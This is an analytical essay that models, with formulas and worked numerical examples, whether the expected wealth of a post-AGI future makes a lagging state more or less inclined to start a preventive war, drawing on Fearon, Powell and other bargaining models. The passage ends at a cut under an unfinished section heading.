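# Whether a richer expected future raises the cost of war or the reward of preventive action

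## Preventive war and the richer future that advanced AI might bring

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because its leaders expect to be in a worse position later. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that writers on international relations since Thucydides have traced wars to uneven growth and the resulting shifts of power. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Some researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, to make the world many times richer. Some also expect the first country that has it to gain a lead nobody else can close. If both groups are right, a war just before AGI would put far more at risk than earlier wars did, and winning it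 would also be worth far more.

Suppose two states have quarrelled for years over a strait and its shipping tolls. State B's laboratories are perhaps two years from AGI, and state A's are well behind. Both governments believe their economies will grow many times over once AGI is in wide use. A's generals report that they could probably destroy B's data centres and win the resulting war if they attacked this year, but probably not in five years. Nobody in A's government thinks B is about to attack. Should the expectation of a much richer future make A's leaders more or less willing to strike?

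This is a question about preventive war because B has no plans to attack. A preemptive attack is one a state makes because its leaders believe the enemy is about to strike. The political scientist James Fearon illustrates that problem with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can rule out that the other will. Their danger comes from the advantage of shooting first, while A's comes from the trend, and A's leaders would feel it even if striking first brought no advantage. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, judges that preventive motives have been more common and important than preemptive ones.

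Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, locates the motive in leaders' perceptions of decline and their fear of its consequences. He expects it to be stronger the faster a state thinks it is declining, the further behind it thinks it will end up, and the more likely it thinks a later war is. So A's leaders need not be right about B's laboratories for the motive to work on them. (Usage is loose in writing about AI. Some authors say "pre-emptive" when they mean a war to stop a rival from ever reaching superintelligence, that is, AI far more capable than people. Such a war is preventive in the sense used here.)

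### Why states usually settle

War destroys things, and both sides know this before they start. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a short essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville. Both do better if Weakville hands over 80 percent of what they would have fought about.

Because war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, both can do better by settling. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and fighting would destroy a tenth of it. Strongland can then expect 72 from a war (80 percent of the remaining 90) and Weakville 18. Any settlement that gives Strongland more than 72 and less than 82 leaves both better off than fighting. These figures are only an illustration, but the reasoning follows *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), which describes war as shrinking the pie that the two sides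 are dividing.

It follows that "the gains looked bigger than the costs" does not explain a war between rational governments. Strongland might expect to profit handsomely from fighting, and a deal would still have been better for it. Fearon therefore asks what prevented the deal. He finds two good answers. Each side may have private knowledge of its own strength or resolve, along with reasons to bluff about it. Or the two may see a bargain they both like and be unable to trust each other to keep it. (He considers a third possibility, a prize that nobody can divide, and finds it less convincing, since states can usually add side payments or link the dispute to another one. He also leaves aside leaders who are irrational, or who enjoy the benefits of a war while others pay for it, though he thinks the latter matter a good deal in practice.)

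The second answer is the one that matters for a declining state. Suppose A and B agree today on a fair split of the tolls, but both governments know that in five years B will be much stronger and able to demand new terms. B would promise to stay moderate to keep A from attacking while B is still weak. But no court can hold B to that promise, so A's leaders have to compare a war now with a peace whose terms they expect to get steadily worse. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell traces it to large and rapid shifts in power, and a sudden breakthrough in AI could well cause such a shift.

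### How much richer

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy vary far more than ordinary economic forecasts do. The economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast is among the lowest. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports his estimate that AI would add a total of 0.93 to 1.16 percent to American GDP over ten years, or 1.4 to 1.56 percent with a large investment boom. At the paper's trend growth rate of 2.07 percent a year, the economy would grow by about 23 percent over a decade without this boost and by 24 or 25 percent with it. If A's leaders believed Acemoglu, they would have little reason to consider AI's economic gains when thinking about war.

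The same paper takes its high scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, who suggests that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. At 30 percent a year, output would grow almost fourteenfold in ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the fullest argument for explosive technological progress, based on growth in research effort. Human research effort grows at about 4 percent a year. They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. They estimate that once AI matches human researchers, AI research effort would grow about ten-million-fold over the following decade,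 even if the computing power used to train AI stopped growing at that point and AI did nothing to speed up its own improvement. In their model, that is enough for three centuries of progress at the present pace.

Next, robots would build factories that build more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could then double every few years, or even every few months. In one of their toy examples, automated factories multiply by 1.75 every two years, or about sixteenfold in ten. They note that this growth in physical output might not show up in GDP, because a sector that becomes hugely productive often shrinks as a share of the economy, as American farming did. They also expect much longer healthy lives and better tools for governing and cooperating.

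The usual objection is that research needs more than thinking. Drug trials would still take time, and a million brilliant chemists would still have to share laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science could race ahead while others lag, that simulations could replace some experiments, and that AI could design the rest extremely well. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. In a footnote, they are less sure. If extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel, the ten-million-fold increase only just produces the tenfold speed-up, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find.

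Many people dispute the highest growth forecasts. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon as a sceptic about AI, and the security analyst Paul Scharre for the point that even the best ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Jones has compared futures with explosive growth to ones where bottlenecks hold it back, and Davidson has worked out how demanding the conditions are under which automating AI research produces explosive growth. Acemoglu adds that a cost saving is not the same as a welfare gain. On the other side, Rendall and colleagues point to a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These experts may know less about industrial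 production than about AI.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) collects published estimates of AI's effect on productivity and attributes their spread to differences in method and time horizon. That seems right for the two ends described here, which partly answer different questions. Acemoglu estimates AI's near-term effect on the economy, while MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what happens after AI can replace human researchers. A government that fears a rival's AGI is concerned with the second question, so Acemoglu's small number is weak evidence about the future it has in mind. The arguments about bottlenecks are directly relevant to that future.

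The beliefs of A's leaders matter more to their decision than economists' conclusions. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Such leaders would plan for roughly ordinary growth, so the prospect of great riches would make them neither less nor more likely to start a preventive war.

### Two answers to A's question

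Suppose, though, that A's leaders do expect the world to become many times richer. One adviser tells them that this is the worst possible time for a war. Fighting an advanced rival would wreck chip plants, power grids and laboratories, and kill many of the people who know how to run them, and the rich future is supposed to depend on all of these. The richer that future, the more A would lose. A also doesn't need to come first to do well. If output grows many times over, a modest share would leave A's citizens far better off than they are today, and Drexler (2024) argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that fighting for a bigger share then makes little sense. Scarcity might even largely disappear as a source of conflict, a hope that Rendall and colleagues report alongside their worries.

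A second adviser asks who will own these riches. If B reaches superintelligence alone, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. The LessWrong essay puts the chance of that above 50 percent, though this is its author's personal judgement and isn't based on a model. Once B had such a lead, nobody could make it honour earlier treaties, and A's share of the new wealth would depend on B's goodwill. In a poor future that would mean humiliation and a modest material loss for A, but in a very rich one A could lose most of an enormous fortune, perhaps permanently, along with its independence. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the related point that a country willing to reinvest more and regulate less could outgrow the others industrially so fast that power shifted decisively to it.

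Rendall and colleagues take the second adviser seriously, since states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But they also point out that A might be unable to destroy B's programme, and that the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to imagine either attacking the other over something as harmless-looking as a data centre. Still, they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself very quickly.

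The two advisers' arguments are compatible. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* grants that shared abundance would be very attractive compared with nuclear war if A could be sure of getting its share. But a richer future increases both what war would destroy and what A would lose by being subordinated, and the advisers disagree about which matters more.

### The six quantities

A lawsuit illustrates the six variables needed to state the problem exactly. (Fearon notes that his account of miscalculation in crises parallels work on bargaining before trial.) Ada and Ben own a bakery together. They are quarrelling over the delivery van, and Ben will soon come into money that will let him take control of the business. A developer is building two thousand flats across the road, so the bakery will do very well. Ada can sue now, while she still has a good case. She gets both the van and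 the bakery if she wins, and neither if she loses.

| Symbol | For Ada | For state A |
|---|---|---|
| v | The value of the van | The value of what is in dispute today, such as the strait |
| F | The bakery's profits in all the years to come, at their value today | The discounted value of the post-AI future: the wealth, security and other benefits people expect once advanced AI is in wide use |
| q | Her chance of winning if she sues now | A's chance of winning if it fights now |
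| s | The share of the future profits she expects if she does not sue | The share of F that A expects if it keeps the peace |
| c | Her lawyer's bill | A's fixed cost of war in lives, capital and spending, which does not grow with F |
| k | The share of future profits that a public feud would destroy | The share of F that war destroys |

"Discounted" in the row for F means that later gains count for less. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, £100 received in ten years is worth about £61 now. A patient government therefore has a larger F than an impatient one, even when both expect the same growth.

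Ada's lawyer charges the same with or without the flats across the road, so c doesn't change. But a feud that permanently drives away a tenth of the customers costs much more once two thousand households live opposite. This is the first adviser's point, and it depends on k. Being pushed down to a fifth of the profits also costs Ada more when the bakery is more profitable. This is the second adviser's point, and it depends on how far s falls short of what she could expect from suing. She can look up her lawyer's rates and ask for an opinion on her case, but to estimate s she has to guess how Ben will behave once he is in charge.

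## When the size of the future changes the decision to attack

A's leaders can use the six quantities to calculate the value of war and the value of peace, then compare them. Suppose for now that they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages, so a 60 percent chance of getting 100 is worth 60 to them.

If A fights now, it wins with probability q. Winning brings it the strait, worth v, and whatever the war leaves of the post-AI future, which is (1−k)F. Losing brings it nothing, and it pays c either way. So war is worth

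q(v + (1−k)F) − c

Peace brings A a share s of the future, worth sF. (How big that share is depends on the terms B could impose once it is stronger.) Peace also brings A whatever B offers today. To prevent an attack, B might hand over the strait and all the tolls. It can't hand over more than that, so peace is worth at most

v + sF

Fearon's model of preventive war has the same limit on concessions. The most a rising state can offer a declining one is to demand nothing in the first period, and sometimes the declining state still does better by attacking.

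A attacks when war is worth more than this best possible peace. Moving every term that contains F to the left gives the rule:

F[q(1−k) − s] > (1−q)v + c

The right-hand side is A's expected loss from fighting, apart from the future. A could have had the strait without a fight, but war brings a 1−q chance of losing it, in addition to the loss c. The bracket on the left is the share of the future A can expect from war minus the share it can expect from peace.

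When the rule holds, nothing B could give up today would stop the attack. A might also attack when the rule doesn't hold, if B offered too little.

### What happens as F grows

The effect of a richer future depends on whether the value of the strait and the cost of war rise too. Both might, since tolls could grow with world trade and a richer country could lose more when its soldiers are killed and its cities are destroyed. If the strait is always worth 5 percent of F and the war always costs A 10 percent of F, then F appears in every term and cancels out. A attacks if q(1−k) − s is more than 0.05(1−q) + 0.10, whether the world is about to become ten or a thousand times richer.

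(A cost that grows like this isn't the fixed c defined earlier, but it isn't quite the same as k either. A pays it even if it loses, while the destruction measured by k only costs A something if it wins, since otherwise it would have had no part of that future. With a 60 percent chance of victory, destroying a tenth of the future lowers the value of war by 0.06F. A direct cost of a tenth of F lowers it by 0.10F.)

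Now suppose that v and c stay the same while F grows. Everything then depends on the sign of the bracket. If it is positive, the left-hand side eventually exceeds any fixed amount, and A attacks once F is larger than

[(1−q)v + c] / [q(1−k) − s]

If the bracket is negative, A never attacks, and a larger F strengthens peace by increasing what A would lose by attacking.

The bracket is zero when k = 1 − s/q. If war would destroy a larger share of the future than this, A's first adviser is right that the prospect of great riches is a reason to keep the peace. If it would destroy a smaller share, the second adviser is right, as long as the future is rich enough.

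This makes the wide range of growth forecasts less of a problem. A's leaders need a good estimate of F only if they think k is below the turning point. If they are confident that a war would destroy more than that, they can reject an attack without deciding whether Acemoglu's or Aschenbrenner's forecast is more accurate.

### An example in numbers

In this made-up example, the strait is worth 1 and all other values are multiples of that. War would cost A 2 (c = 2). A has a 60 percent chance of winning now (q = 0.6) and expects 30 percent of the future if it keeps the peace (s = 0.3). A wouldn't fight over the strait alone, because the war would be worth 0.6 − 2 = −1.4 to A, and B would rather hand over the strait than fight for it.

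The right-hand side of the rule is 0.4 × 1 + 2 = 2.4. If war would destroy a tenth of the future, the bracket is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.24, so A attacks once F exceeds 10. The turning point is k = 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so A never attacks if war would destroy half of the future or more.

| F | Best possible peace | War if k = 0.1 | War if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
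| 20 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 31.0 | 52.6 | 22.6 |

When k is 0.1, war becomes better than peace at F = 10, and its advantage grows as F increases. When k is 0.6, peace is better than war by 3 at F = 10 and by 8.4 at F = 100.

Close to the turning point, a small disagreement about k greatly changes how large F must be to justify attacking. A general who thinks the war would destroy 40 percent of the future should recommend attacking only if F is above 40, but one who thinks it would destroy 49 percent should do so only if F is above 400.

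By the same arithmetic, with k at 0.1, A needs at least a 60 percent chance of winning when F is 10, but only 47 percent when F is 20 and 36 percent when F is 100. However large F becomes, the required chance never falls below s/(1−k), which here is a third. So a rich enough future could lead a risk-neutral government to start a war that it expects to lose.

A larger s makes A less inclined to attack. If A expected half of the future instead of 30 percent, F would have to pass 60 before A attacked, and if it expected 54 percent or more, A would never attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't trample on them if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. It concludes that such reassurance might keep rivals from becoming worried enough to start a preventive war, especially if they were initially unsure about American intentions.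 But reassurance works only if A believes it, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is pessimistic about that.

B also has to concede enough. When F is 8 and k is 0.1, war is worth 2.92 to A, and peace without any concession is worth 2.4. B can prevent the attack only by giving up slightly more than half of the strait. If B misjudges A and offers only a third, A attacks even though a deal was available.

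### Fixed and proportional costs in the standard models

Political scientists rarely discuss whether the cost of war grows with the prize, but their models differ on this point, and the difference is crucial to A's question.

Fearon sets the value of everything in dispute at 1 and measures the cost of war relative to that. He points out that if two states had little to gain from beating each other, this relative cost would be large even if they expected hardly any damage. If the value in dispute grows and the damage doesn't, the relative cost shrinks. In his illustration, two people bargain over $100, and either can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

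Suppose the prize grows to $1,000 and fighting still costs each side $20. Fighting is now worth $480 to each side, so both prefer a split only if each gets between $480 and $520. The range of possible deals is still $40 wide, but that is now 4 percent of the prize instead of 40 percent. If the cost had also risen to $200, the range would still cover 40 percent.

*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of formal models, presents a model in which two states divide a resource every year and can't make binding promises about later years. A war costs each side a fixed amount once and gives the winner the whole resource forever. If one side's chance of winning is about to rise, and both sides are patient enough, no series of yearly deals can keep the peace.

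Suppose the rising side's chance of winning is about to rise from 40 to 50 percent, and a war would cost each side two years' output of the whole resource. If next year's gains count 90 percent as much as this year's, all later years together are worth 9 times this one, and the theorem doesn't rule out peace. If next year's gains count 99 percent as much, the later years are worth 99 times this one, and war is unavoidable. Patience has the same effect as a larger F. As Baliga and Sjöström explain, one year's output is insignificant compared with the future at stake, so the rising side can't offer enough today to make up for what the other will lose. In a footnote they add that the one-time cost of war is also small compared with the value of eliminating the opponent for good.

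This conclusion depends on the war leaving the resource intact. In Powell's model, fighting destroys a fraction of the disputed territory, as in the case of Strongland and Weakville. His simplest example has no other cost, so doubling the territory's value would not change the decision to attack. Real wars destroy part of what is disputed and also impose fixed costs, so the attack rule includes both c and k. A model with only a fixed cost will exaggerate the danger of a richer future, because the bracket in its attack rule is positive whenever A expects a larger share from war than from peace.

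### Scale invariance

So far A's leaders have been risk-neutral, but most people would rather have 50 for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing. Economists represent this by giving each level of wealth a number, its utility, and assuming that people choose the option with the highest average utility. One common formula is

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where γ (gamma) measures how strongly a person dislikes risk. A γ of 0 means risk neutrality, and a γ of 0.5 makes utility proportional to the square root of wealth. At γ = 1 the formula breaks down and economists use the logarithm, ln x, instead. They call the whole family "constant relative risk aversion", because a person with such a utility function will give up the same percentage of his wealth to avoid a gamble over a given percentage of it, however rich he is.

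Multiplying every possible outcome by 10 multiplies every utility by 10^(1−γ). This factor is positive and the same for war and peace, so whichever option had the higher average utility still has it. With logarithmic utility, ln(10x) equals ln 10 + ln x, so both options gain the same amount. The choice stays the same in either case, a property called scale invariance. Diminishing returns to wealth therefore can't by themselves make a richer future more or less peaceful.

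Scale invariance fails when one of the outcomes doesn't grow with the rest. The table below shows A's total wealth in each outcome when A has a 60 percent chance of winning. The last two columns show the certain sum that A's leaders would consider just as good as the war. They attack if that sum is larger than the value of peace.

| | Victory | Defeat | Peace | War is worth (square root) | War is worth (logarithm) |
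|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 10 | 40 | 48: attack | 37: keep the peace |
| Everything grows tenfold | 900 | 100 | 400 | 484: attack | 374: keep the peace |
| Defeat stays at 10 | 900 | 10 | 400 | 371: keep the peace | 149: keep the peace |
| Peace stays at 40 | 900 | 100 | 40 | 484: attack | 374: attack |

In the third row, a defeated A is left with bare survival however rich the world becomes. Leaders with square-root utility, who would have attacked in the poorer world, now keep the peace. In the fourth row, A's outcome under peace stays the same instead, perhaps because B would keep all the new wealth and leave A with roughly today's standard of living. Leaders with logarithmic utility, who were peaceful before, now attack. So the effect of a richer future depends on which outcome does not improve for A as the world gets richer.

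A's existing wealth can have a similar effect. If A keeps 100 whatever happens and is gambling over another 5, even cautious leaders will judge the gamble almost entirely by its average outcome. If the amount at stake grows to 5,000 while the 100 stays the same, A is gambling over nearly everything it could own, and cautious leaders will want better odds.

With square-root utility, ruin (a total loss) doesn't disturb scale invariance, because ten times zero is still zero. But with logarithmic utility, or the formula with γ above 1, the utility of zero is minus infinity. Leaders with such preferences would refuse any war with the slightest chance of ruin, whatever they stood to gain, as long as peace carried no such chance. Hardly anybody behaves like that, so it makes more sense to give ruin a very low but finite value. That value doesn't grow with F, so ruin then works like the defeat in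 the third row.

### Disasters that war does not change

A's leaders might also fear that advanced AI itself will cause a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) analyses two states racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes most of the prize if the AI does what its developers intend. If it doesn't, both states suffer the same disaster, whichever of them built the AI. The expected loss is therefore the same whether a state goes first or waits, so Tan concludes that the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy.

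Tan's states choose whether to deploy AI, while A chooses whether to attack, but the same step works in the attack rule. If AI is as likely to go wrong after a war as after a peaceful settlement, the expected loss is the same on both sides of the rule and cancels out. Fear of such a catastrophe therefore gives A no reason to hold back, however terrible it would be.

The probability of disaster still matters, because it also determines how likely the good future is. If the rich future has only a half chance of happening, the F in the rule is worth half as much, and in the example above the hoped-for future would have to be worth 20 instead of 10 before A attacked. In Tan's formula too, the prize must be larger the less likely the AI is to work as intended. The cancelling also requires that war not change the odds of disaster. If A thinks B is careless, a worse disaster is an extra reason to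 attack B, but if A thinks a war would make everyone careless, a worse disaster is a reason not to attack.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits survives and only a failed first strike brings disaster. Suppose a first strike has a 60 percent chance of disarming the enemy, and carrying it out means a loss of 2. If failure would mean a loss of 100, striking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 70. If failure would mean a loss of 1,000, the prize has to be worth more than 670. If the chance of success is only 10 percent and failure would mean a loss of 100, the prize has to be worth more than 920.

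Here a big enough disaster does deter A, but for any fixed loss from failure, some prize would be large enough to justify the strike. That seems wrong for nuclear war, because an exchange that destroyed A as a society would also make it lose its share of the post-AI future, and this loss grows with F. If A could expect to keep 30 percent of the future by waiting, the loss from failure has to include that 30 percent.

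### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats q as a number that A's leaders know. Besides secret information, Fearon gives two reasons governments disagree about who would win. Leaders may come to believe their own nationalist rhetoric, and analysts may read the same complicated evidence differently. AI makes q harder to know. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities like planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already hacked its systems.

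Uncertainty alone wouldn't change a risk-neutral government's choice, since only the average estimate of q matters to the rule, but overconfidence would. Suppose F is 100, k is 0.1 and A's leaders believe they have a 60 percent chance when it is really 30 percent. They expect war to leave them 21.6 better off than peace, but on average it leaves them 5.7 worse off. Even if estimates were right on average across governments, those that attacked would tend to be the ones that had overestimated their chances.

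If B is overconfident, the assumption that it will concede whatever it must may also fail. In Fearon's $100 example, if both people are certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, so no split can satisfy both.

The rule can at best show which changes would make an attack more tempting. It can't be expected to predict individual wars. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient, and explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

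The model also leaves out every country except A and B. Allies of B could lower A's chance of winning or raise its costs, although Baliga and Sjöström note that alliances can also be aggressive and make war more likely. Another country might also lend B the money to buy peace. With F at 20 and k at 0.1, A gains 2.4 times the value of the strait by attacking, so B could prevent the attack by borrowing slightly more than that and giving it to A. Baliga and Sjöström consider such a loan but point out that if nobody can enforce long-term contracts, the lender has no reason to believe that B will repay.

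The people in A who decide on war may not be the ones who suffer from it, a possibility that Fearon set aside. For leaders who escape the suffering, c is much smaller than it is for the country, but they may also care less about what happens after they leave office, so it isn't clear whether they would be too willing or too reluctant to attack. Powell describes a war that a united country would have avoided, in which factions whose relative power is shifting can't commit to any division of their country's wealth.

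The rule also assumes that keeping the peace costs nothing. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. If A had to spend 5 percent of F on arms to keep the peace, its net share would fall from 30 to 25 percent, and with k at 0.1 it would attack once F passed about 8.3 instead of 10. A might also keep something after a defeat. If it received a tenth of the future that survived the war, the threshold would fall from 10 to about 8.7.

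Finally, the rule counts only A's gains and losses, so B's dead matter only as far as A cares about them. War always leaves A and B with less in total than the v + F they started with, so a government that gave B's citizens the same weight as its own would never attack under this rule. Many people would go further and say that attacking a country that isn't planning to attack you is wrong even when the attacker gains from it. Rousseau, in a passage that Baliga and Sjöström quote, thought that many offensive wars were attempts to protect what the attacker already had, but he still called them "unjust precautions".

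## Why a more valuable future can make bargaining fail

The attack rule treats s, A's share of the future in peacetime, as known to A's leaders, but s depends mostly on B. Suppose the two governments sign a treaty this year that promises A half of everything AI brings. In five years B is much stronger, and its government announces that A will get only a fifth. A can threaten war, but by then it would probably lose, so B only has to offer slightly more than A could expect from fighting. A's leaders should therefore base their estimate of s mainly on how a war in five years would go, and give little weight to the percentage in the treaty.

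This is the commitment problem again. B might gladly give up a larger share of the future to prevent an attack, but A will ignore a promise to do so unless the two states can make it credible.

### Fearon's condition for preventive war

Fearon put this into a formula. States A and B divide a resource worth 1 every year. Each year B proposes a division, and A either accepts it or fights. A war costs each side c once and gives the winner the whole resource for good. B's chance of winning rises from p1 in the first year to p2 from the second year on. Both states weight next year's gains by δ (delta), so if δ is 0.9, those gains count 90 percent as much as this year's.

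Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, works through the algebra, starting with the second year. By then B has finished rising, so it offers A exactly what A could get by fighting, and A accepts. B keeps everything the two states save by avoiding the war. In the first year, the best B can do is hand over the whole resource for that year. A fights anyway if

δp2 − p1 > c(1−δ)²

The left-hand side grows with B's future strength. The right-hand side is the cost of war multiplied twice by 1−δ. The first factor is there because A bears the cost of war once but enjoys the prize every year, so the cost matters less to a patient A. The second is there because peace only postpones A's loss by a year, since next year B will offer terms that are as bad for A as a war would be, including its cost.

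Suppose A's chance of winning is about to fall from 60 to 30 percent (so p1 is 0.4 and p2 is 0.7), and a war would cost each side half a year's worth of the resource.

| δ | δp2 − p1 | c(1−δ)² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.125 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.08 | Peace |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.045 | War |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.005 | War |
| 0.99 | 0.293 | 0.00005 | War |

As δ approaches 1, the cost term vanishes and the condition becomes p2 > p1. An extremely patient A would fight over any lasting loss of strength, and no fixed cost would deter it.

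A richer future has the same effect as patience here too. Suppose AI makes every later year worth many times as much as this one, and let F be the present value of all those later years. The condition then becomes

F(p2 − p1) > p1 + c(1−δ)

This is the attack rule for a war that destroys nothing (k = 0) and a strait worth 1, except that c is reduced to c(1−δ). The difference p2 − p1 is how much A's chance of winning falls if A waits.

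Bargaining fails, as Baliga and Sjöström explain, because B can't compensate A with future resources. If F is 100 and A's chance of winning falls by 30 percentage points, A loses about 30 by waiting, and B can offer only this year's resource, worth 1.

A attacked once F passed 10 in the earlier example, where A expected a fixed 30 percent of the future and war would destroy a tenth of it. If B can instead push A down to what A could get from a later war, which A would have a 30 percent chance of winning, A attacks once F passes about 4.4. At that size, A would expect to lose more than it gained from a later war, so B could leave A with nothing.

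### Powell's generalisation

Powell's 2006 paper shows that bargaining can fail whoever makes the offers, so war in Fearon's model does not depend on B making all of them. A won't settle for less than it could get by fighting now, and next year B won't settle for less than it could get by fighting then. If A's minimum and B's discounted minimum add up to more than the total to be shared, no agreement can satisfy both. Powell finds the same pattern in preventive wars, in attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over territory that would make its owner stronger.

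Applied to Fearon's set-up, this reasoning replaces c(1−δ)² with the larger c(1−δ²). In the earlier case, B's chance of winning rises from 40 to 50 percent and a war costs each side two years' output. When δ is 0.9, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.05. Fearon's cost term is 0.02, so war follows if B makes all the offers. Powell's is 0.38, so a deal is possible if A can get enough of what peace saves. When δ is 0.99, the left-hand side is 0.095 and even Powell's cost term is only about 0.04, so no way of bargaining can prevent the war. In both versions, then, war happens despite its fixed cost if the states are patient enough. But for moderately patient states, the outcome depends on which side gets the savings from peace, and this matters even more when the cost of war grows with the value of the future.

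### Who keeps what peace saves

Suppose a war in five years would destroy the same share k of the future as a war now. A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 now to 0.3 later, and we can call this drop of 0.3 Δ (capital delta). If F is large enough to make the strait and the fixed costs negligible, A can expect 0.6(1−k) of the future from a war now. Its expected share from peace depends on how the two sides would divide the kF that they save by not fighting later.

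If B takes the whole saving, A gets 0.3(1−k), the same as it would get from fighting later. Fighting now would give A 0.6(1−k). Destruction shrinks both amounts by the same proportion, so the difference, Δ(1−k), is positive for any k below 1. A richer future therefore never makes A prefer peace, even if the war would destroy nine tenths of that future.

If the two sides split the saving evenly, A gets another k/2 from peace. War now is then worse for A once k exceeds

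2Δ / (1 + 2Δ)

which is 0.375 when Δ is 0.3.

| Share of the future destroyed (k) | A's share from war now | From peace, if B takes the whole saving | From peace, if they split it evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

More generally, the turning point is Δ divided by the sum of Δ and A's part of the saving. If A could get only a tenth of the saving, war would have to destroy three quarters of the future before a richer future made A more peaceful. The earlier turning point of 0.5 assumed that A would get 30 percent of the future however much a later war might destroy, but B has no reason to keep A's share fixed in this way.

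Neither extreme seems likely. B has a great deal to lose from a later war, so A could threaten one to demand better terms. But that war would also wreck A's share of the future, so B might not believe the threat. B could also rise so far that it would win later with hardly any damage. Peace would then save almost nothing, A would have nothing to bargain with, and only the destruction caused by a war now could make A hesitate. Bismarck, whom Tingley quotes from Levy's work, came to think that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death". The comparison is apt if war would destroy nearly everything, though even then, under the rule, a risk-neutral A would choose war if it expected B to take the whole saving. It seems doubtful that any government would reason like that.

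### When peace is expensive

In the models so far, war breaks out because one side is declining. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, show that two equal states can end up fighting too. Their states can't sign a binding treaty on arms, so each must pay for an army every year to protect its share of a yearly prize. A war destroys part of one year's prize and eliminates the loser, and the winner no longer needs an army. Fighting is therefore an investment, and it pays off if

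(δ / (1−δ)) × yearly arms spending of both sides > the amount the war destroys

The left-hand side is what the two states would spend on arms in all the later years of peace. It grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so two sufficiently patient states fight.

McBride and Skaperdas trace the idea through several earlier models, including one that Garfinkel and Skaperdas published in 2000. Winning today brings resources that make it easier to win tomorrow, so the victor's advantage compounds, and war becomes more likely the more the future matters. When the two sides are equal and can pay each other off freely, the formula shows that the gain from war is the money neither side will have to spend on arms. The victor's growing advantage is also the loser's growing disadvantage, so for two risk-neutral states with equal chances it adds nothing to the average payoff.

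In Fearon's model, B could prevent the war by borrowing enough against its rich future to compensate A. McBride and Skaperdas point out that no payment would prevent war in their model, because armed peace leaves the two states with less in total than war does.

A longer future and a richer one have different effects. If the yearly prize becomes ten times larger and armies cost the same, war destroys ten times as much and settlement becomes more attractive. If the states choose how much to arm, as they do in an appendix to the paper, their arms spending grows in proportion to the prize, so scale invariance again holds and the size of the prize doesn't affect the choice between war and settlement. But AI would change the proportions because it would make later years much richer than this one. If arms spending rises with later wealth while a war destroys only part of this year's output, a post-AI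 future makes war more attractive, just as a longer future does.

The conclusion changes if the destruction lasts. *The Costs of Conflict*, by Smith, Houser and colleagues, uses a model in which war damage is permanent. Over n years, peace is better if n times the yearly destruction exceeds n−1 times the yearly arms spending. Suppose the prize is 100 a year, the two sides together spend 20 a year on arms, and a war would permanently reduce the prize by 30 a year. Peace is then better however long the future is. If the destruction lasted only one year, war would be better in any future of three years or more.

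A rich future favours peace in this model if war would destroy a larger share of it than the two sides would spend on arms. A and B might easily meet this condition, since few countries spend more than a small part of their income on defence. But a race for AI could make the armed peace much more expensive.

### Why a longer future usually helps cooperation

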